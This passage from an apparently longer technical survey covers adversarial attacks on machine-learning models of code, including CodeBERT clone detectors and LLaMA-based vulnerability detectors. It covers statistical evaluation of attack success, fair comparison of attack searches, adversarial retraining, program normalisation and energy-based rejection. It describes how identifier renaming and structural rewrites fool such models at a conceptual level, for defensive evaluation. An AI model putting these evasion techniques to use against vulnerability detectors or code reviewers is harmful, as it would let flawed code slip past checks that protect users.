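MHM's 921 successes in 1,000 attacks on ASTNN give an interval of 90.3% to 93.6%. This puts robust accuracy between about 6% and 10%, ignoring the small uncertainty in the clean accuracy. Three successes in 10 attacks give an interval of 11% to 60%, which is too wide to conclude much from.

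The interval reflects only the uncertainty from which programs happened to be sampled. It does not cover a change to another programming language or source of code. Repeating the attack on the same programs shows how much the search's random choices matter, but it doesn't enlarge the sample. With a language model, the tester also has to separate the effect of a rewrite from the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

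When two attacks use the same programs, the tester should compare them program by program. In the earlier example, attack A succeeded on 60 programs and attack B on 50. Only A succeeded on 30 programs, and only B on 20. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. If A had instead succeeded on all of B's 50 programs and 10 more, the chance of such an uneven split would be 0.2%. The success rates are 60% and 50% in both cases, so a reader can't tell the cases apart without the result for each program.

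Asgari and colleagues found that researchers seldom tested whether differences were statistically significant. They recommend publishing the models' raw predictions so that readers can make such comparisons themselves. Duan and colleagues ran a paired test, adjusted for the number of comparisons, and found that Strike's lead over its strongest rival was significant in all nine combinations of task and model. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not show which part of Strike produced it.

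### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two search methods, a tester should give both the same programs, transformations, candidate names and query limit, and discard invalid programs in the same way. Otherwise, a mismatch in any of these could explain the difference in results. A tester comparing complete attacks can let the transformations and names differ, but should not then credit the search method with the result.

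Duan and colleagues compared complete attacks, running each rival with its recommended settings, so the attacks differed in their edits, names and search limits. They describe a validity filter for Strike's successes but mention none for its rivals'. If the rivals' successes were not filtered, the comparison would tend to understate Strike's lead.

A comparison should also include random search with the same edits and the same number of queries. If random search succeeds on 85% of programs and a new method on 90%, most of the new method's success comes from the edits and the number of queries.

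CARROT's experiments included random search, but with a much smaller budget than the gradient-guided search. For functionality classification, the random renaming search could test one version in each of 100 rounds. The gradient-guided search could test 40 versions in each of 50 rounds, or 2,000 versions, although it usually stopped much sooner. The difference in their results therefore reflects both the benefit of gradients and the benefit of a larger budget.

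### A checklist for a robustness claim

The questions below apply to any reported attack. The answers are for Strike's attack on CodeBERT's clone detector, which had a success rate of 41.98%.

| Question | Answer for this result |
|---|---|
| How good was the model before the attack? | It labelled 96.32% of 4,000 pairs correctly, so it was not a weak classifier on this data. |
| What counts as success? | A correct label becomes wrong. Duan and colleagues do not give separate rates for clones and non-clones. |
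| What robust accuracy is left? | At most 0.9632 × 0.5802, or about 56%, if the adversarial programs are valid. |
| How large is the sampling error? | The success rate is between about 40% and 44%, if the attack covered every correctly labelled pair. |
| What did the attacker need? | The model's probabilities, the correct labels, a public collection of code and a separate language model. |
| What did the attack cost? | About 906 queries per pair, plus about five requests to the language model. |
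| Which edits could it make? | Dead code, loop and branch rewrites, reordering and renaming. |
| Do the programs still behave the same? | They passed static checks, but nobody ran them. |
| Would a reader notice the edits? | The average embedding similarity of 96.7% can't answer this. People rated a small sample as fairly natural. |
| Was the comparison fair? | The attacks used the same task and model, but different edits, names and search limits. There was no random search. |
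| What can the reader conclude? | An attacker with these resources can probably make this detector fail on about two in five of the pairs it gets right. The result does not show that Strike's search method is better than its rivals', or how the detector would cope with everyday edits. |

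## Retraining on adversarial programs and other repairs

In adversarial training, a developer adds programs that fool a model to the training data, with their correct labels, and trains the model again. A tester with only black-box access has to pass the programs to the model's owner for retraining. Another repair is to rewrite every program into a standard form before it is passed to the model.

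### Training against the worst rewrite

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters w to lower the average of a loss L(w, x, y), which is high when the model gives program x's correct label y a low probability. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead minimise the loss on the most damaging rewrite that an imagined adversary could choose. Their adversary applies k transformations in sequence. Let q be one such sequence, including any new names it needs, let Qᵏ be the set of all such sequences, and let q(x) be the program that results. Training then looks for

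min over w of E[ max over q ∈ Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

where E is the average over the training programs.

Suppose three permitted rewrites of a program lower the probability of its correct label from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30. If the loss is −log p, the losses are 0.16, 0.22 and 1.20. One-off augmentation adds rewrites to the data before training starts. A random choice among these three will usually be one that the model already handles well. Adversarial training in the strict sense uses the third, the one with the highest loss. Once the model learns to handle that rewrite, a different one becomes the worst, so the developer has to keep searching as training proceeds.

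Many studies attack a trained model, add the successful adversarial programs to its training data once, and retrain it. Those programs caused errors in the original model, but they may not be the most damaging ones for the retrained model.

Searching for the worst sequence of transformations during training takes a lot of computation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding it is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They therefore train against single transformations (k = 1). Before training, they apply each of their eight transformations to every program, leaving a blank for the new name or text. During training, they only have to fill the blanks using gradients and pick the worst of the eight results. A developer can compute these gradients even when an attacker cannot.

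The table shows how much each kind of training raised the F1 score under a one-edit attack, compared with ordinary training. Each figure is an average over four Java and Python datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Token model | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| One random rewrite per program | +3.9 | −0.2 |
| Worst of eight edits, random names | +10.5 | +3.0 |
| Worst of eight edits, names chosen by gradient | +13.9 | +5.9 |

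Random augmentation didn't help code2seq, and the strongest training helped it less than half as much as it helped the token model. On unaltered code, the strongest training didn't hurt either model much, and it often helped. On one Python dataset, the token model's score rose from 28.9 to 36.2.

Adversarial training with single edits also made the token model more robust to attacks that combined five edits. On one Java dataset, five-edit attacks lowered the normally trained model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the adversarially trained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7. The attack tried a random sample of five-edit sequences, so a more thorough search might lower the scores further.

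### Replaying old programs and attacking again

There are three common ways to test a retrained model, and they answer different questions.

- Replay: give the retrained model adversarial programs that an attack found on the old model. This shows whether the model has learned to handle failures of a known kind.
- The same attack afresh: run the search again on the retrained model. This shows whether someone with the same tool can still find failures.
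- A different attack: use another search or other edits. This shows whether the improvement goes beyond the attack that supplied the training examples.

Suppose a model fails when the variable `count` is renamed to `nil`, and retraining corrects this. The model now passes when retested on the same adversarial program, but a new search may find that renaming the variable to `acc` now fools it just as well.

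Replay also has a misleading baseline. The old model scores 0% on the stored programs by construction. With two labels, a new model that guessed at random would score about 50%, which looks like a large improvement. A replay test therefore needs a control, such as a model retrained for the same time on unaltered programs only.

### What retraining achieved

In the first black-box study, Zhang and colleagues used MHM to generate 2,000 adversarial programs from the training set, added them to its 38,924 programs, and trained new models from scratch. They then ran a fresh MHM attack on the new models.

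| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 71.3% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| ASTNN | 92.1% | 54.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |

After retraining, robust accuracy rose from about 27% to 50% for the LSTM and from 8% to 44% for ASTNN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added programs broke the link between names and labels, so the models relied less on names. They also tried adding between 1,000 and 3,000 programs, and found that beyond a certain number, more examples made the models more robust but less accurate. They did not test a different attack, so the gain may be smaller against one that chooses names differently.

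The CloneGen study used an easier test for its retrained clone detectors. Zhang and colleagues doubled the training data by adding rewritten programs from all four of CloneGen's searches, then reused the test sets from before retraining. They made the added programs by running the searches again on the original dataset, so the new training data probably included other versions of the test programs.

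They report that after retraining, 13.2% of the reinforcement learner's pairs still escaped ASTNN and 15.8% escaped TBCCD. The ASTNN figure is probably too low, for the same reason as the earlier one. The corrected estimate is about 22%, still far below the roughly 78% before retraining.

TBCCD's result is less encouraging. After retraining, it missed slightly more of the learner's clones than the 12.9% it had missed before. Its F1 score still rose from 0.863 to 0.872 because it raised fewer false alarms. On the genetic algorithm's programs, retraining reduced the share of clones that TBCCD missed from 32.9% to 2.9%, so the benefit depended heavily on which search had produced the test programs.

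Wen and colleagues' study is the most informative of these because they ran both a replay and a fresh attack. They used half of each test set to generate adversarial programs, fine-tuned a separate model for each attack, and evaluated it on the other half. The table averages results over seven attacks, three models and four tasks.

| Names used | Success before | Replay after fine-tuning | Fresh attack after fine-tuning |
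|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 46.3% | 22.8% | 37.1% |
| Code-based | 50.4% | 23.4% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning halved the success rate of replayed adversarial programs but reduced that of a fresh attack by only about a fifth. The paper's headline figure, a 37% success rate for attacks on the fine-tuned models, covers only the token-based names.

The averages don't show how much the effect of fine-tuning varied between tasks. With token-based names, the success rate of greedy search on functionality classification fell from about 52% to 38%, and that of beam search on clone detection fell from 16% to 7%. On vulnerability detection, the success rate rose from about 61% to 62% for greedy search and from 62% to 65% for beam search. These small increases could be due to chance, but fine-tuning gave no visible protection against either search on this task.

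Examples from random search were the least useful. In the replay test, fine-tuning on them raised the average success rate by 6 points. The model needs hard examples to learn much, which agrees with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results for random augmentation.

Wen and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by about 11 points on average. On authorship attribution it rose by about 22 points whichever attack supplied the examples, including random search, so the adversarial programs are unlikely to be the main cause of the gain. The extra training, or the ordinary programs mixed in with the adversarial ones, may explain it better.

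In their work on Strike, Duan and colleagues tested whether training on one attack's programs protects a model from other attacks. They divided each test set in two and attacked the first half to obtain training examples. When an attack failed on a program, they used the version that had come closest to succeeding. They then ran every attack on the second half and stored the successful programs as fixed test sets. The retrained models were therefore tested against different attacks, but only on stored programs, so no attack could adapt to them.

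On vulnerability detection, these were the average accuracies on Strike's stored programs:

| Source of the training examples | Accuracy on Strike's programs |
|---|---|
| Strike | 68.6% |
| CODA | 55.4% |
| ALERT | 50.8% |

Detectors trained on ALERT's renamed programs did about as well as random guessing on Strike's programs. Detectors trained on Strike's own examples did better, and they also did best on the programs from CODA and ALERT, probably because their training included a wider range of edits. Still, 68.6% is a modest score for a choice between two labels.

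On clone detection, models trained on programs from ITGen and BeamAttack, which only rename identifiers, scored 77.7% and 75.1% on Strike's programs, while models trained on Strike's examples scored around 90%. Examples from some of the other attacks worked better than Strike's against programs from the same attack. On summarisation, training on Strike's examples brought only small gains. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered code for any task.

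### Rewriting every input to a standard form

Normalisation removes variations an attacker could exploit, rather than training the model to handle them. If a tool converts every `for` loop to a `while` loop before the model reads the program, an attacker gains nothing by swapping the two.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They imagine a graph in which every program is a point, with an arrow from each program to every program that one permitted transformation can produce. Programs that are connected, directly or through others, form a group. A normaliser N replaces each program with one fixed member of its group, and the model f is trained and tested only on these normal forms. If x′ is any permitted rewrite of x, both belong to the same group, so

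N(x′) = N(x), and therefore f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

This guarantee holds for any model and any search, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. But it ensures only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. It covers only the transformations used to build the graph.

Normalising can discard useful evidence. Suppose Ann wrote 30 copies of a program with a `for` loop, and Ben wrote 20 copies that are identical except for a `while` loop. A model that reads the originals can attribute all 50 correctly. After normalisation, all the copies are the same, so the best possible model answers "Ann" every time and is right on 30. But the first model's robust accuracy is zero, because an attacker can turn either version into the other. Wang and colleagues prove that when every permitted transformation can be undone, normalisation allows the same best possible robust accuracy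 as ideal adversarial training.

Finding the exact normal form could mean listing every version of a program, so FastNorm uses a faster approximation. It counts occurrences of 16 features, such as `for` loops and C-style input and output calls, and applies only rewrites that lower the total. A program with three `for` loops, two `printf` calls and none of the other features has a total of 5, so FastNorm stops after at most five rewrites.

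The experiment used the contest programs and tree-search attack of Quiring and colleagues. Wang and colleagues count 42 options among the attack's transformations, and FastNorm covers 35 of them. It leaves out renaming variables and functions, because removing names could hide too much about who wrote a program. The table shows the share of programs that each model attributed correctly.

| Test programs | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, normalised | Random forest, ordinary | Random forest, normalised |
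|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% |
| Attack with the 35 covered options | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 72.3% |
| Attack with all 42 | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| Attack with the other 7, from the normal form | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% | 10.2% | 37.3% |

Normalisation lowered accuracy on unaltered programs by 10 to 14 points because it removes parts of a programmer's style, such as a preference for `printf` or `for` loops. For the normalised models, the first two rows differ by 4 to 5 points because FastNorm is approximate. With an exact normaliser, they would be equal.

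The last two rows show why a defence should be tested with an attack designed for it. The attack with all 42 options can make every edit that the attack with 7 can, yet it lowered the normalised models' accuracy much less. Much of its search must have gone into edits that FastNorm then undid. The normalised random forest's robust accuracy is at most 37.3%, so 70.2% is a large overestimate.

The adversarially trained LSTM had a similar problem. The tree search takes minutes per program, so Wang and colleagues weakened it for training, cutting its depth from 25 to 5 and its random trials per node from 50 to 10. The model reached about 60% accuracy against the weak attack but only 25.1% against the full one. Training still took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had more success training with a weak attack, but their stronger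 test attack only sampled its sequences of transformations. In both studies, the adversarially trained model did better than the one without adversarial training, but a model's accuracy against a weak attack can greatly overstate its accuracy against a strong one.

### Normalising names, and larger models

A normaliser could handle renaming by calling the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance. Swapping two independent declarations would then swap their names, so the normaliser would also have to put such statements into a fixed order. It would discard every name the model could have learned from. Aditi found with hardware assertions that this doesn't always lower accuracy, but it would probably harm summarisation.

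A normaliser is also a program transformation, so its rules need the same checks as an attacker's edits. For example, FastNorm widens every integer type to `long long`. This would be unsuitable for vulnerability detection because it could remove an overflow.

*Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) tested both repairs on LLaMA 3.2, an open language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on adversarial programs restored accuracy on such programs to about its level on unaltered code. Standardising the code before the model classified it made the model more resistant to changed names, but lowered its overall accuracy. So the trade-off in the older authorship models also appears in a language model, at least on this task. Gonçalves recommends combining defences because no single method protects against every attack.

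### Choosing a repair

Retraining makes sense when the developer controls the model, expects many kinds of edit, and wants the model to keep using the evidence in names and style. The training examples should be programs that are hard for the current model, drawn from several attacks that include structural edits. Before relying on the retrained model, the developer should attack it again, using at least one attack that supplied no training examples. If the attacks still succeed often, another round of attacks and retraining may help, but evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that one round leaves most of the problem in place.

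Normalisation is the better choice when a few edits matter most, a tool can reliably undo them, and they carry little information about the correct answer. For example, normalising loop style suits functionality classification but not authorship attribution, where loop style can help identify the author. A team that uses a hosted model can also normalise code before sending it, although the model may do worse on normalised code if it saw little of it in training.

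Wang and colleagues propose combining the two repairs by normalising the edits that a tool can undo, then training adversarially on the rest. This leaves fewer edits to search during training. In their experiment, adversarial training would use the seven options that normalisation does not cover.

If a fresh attack still succeeds often and someone stands to gain from a mistake, the team should restrict what the model can decide. For example, the team could let a vulnerability detector add warnings to those from other tools and reviewers, but not approve code. An attacker who fools the detector would still have to get past the other checks.

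A model can also decline to answer. Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, points out that a classifier trained on 104 programming exercises has to assign every program to one of them, even a program that solves none. The proposed remedy gives each program an energy, calculated from the raw scores f₁, f₂, … that the model turns into probabilities:

E(x) = −log( exp f₁(x) + exp f₂(x) + … )

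Suppose a model with two labels gives one program raw scores of 10 and 2, and another program 1 and −7. The first label gets a probability of 99.97% in both cases, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. But the energies are about −10 and −1, and the higher energy suggests that the second program is unfamiliar. Bui trains the model to widen this gap in energy using unlabelled code from outside the task, and reports that this also made several older models more resistant to rewritten programs.

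Rejecting programs with high energy works best against edits that make a program look strange. Renaming `count` to `nil` leaves a program looking ordinary, and an attacker who can see the energy can search for rewrites that keep it low. A team using this defence should therefore measure how many adversarial programs still get a confident wrong answer and how many ordinary programs the model rejects.
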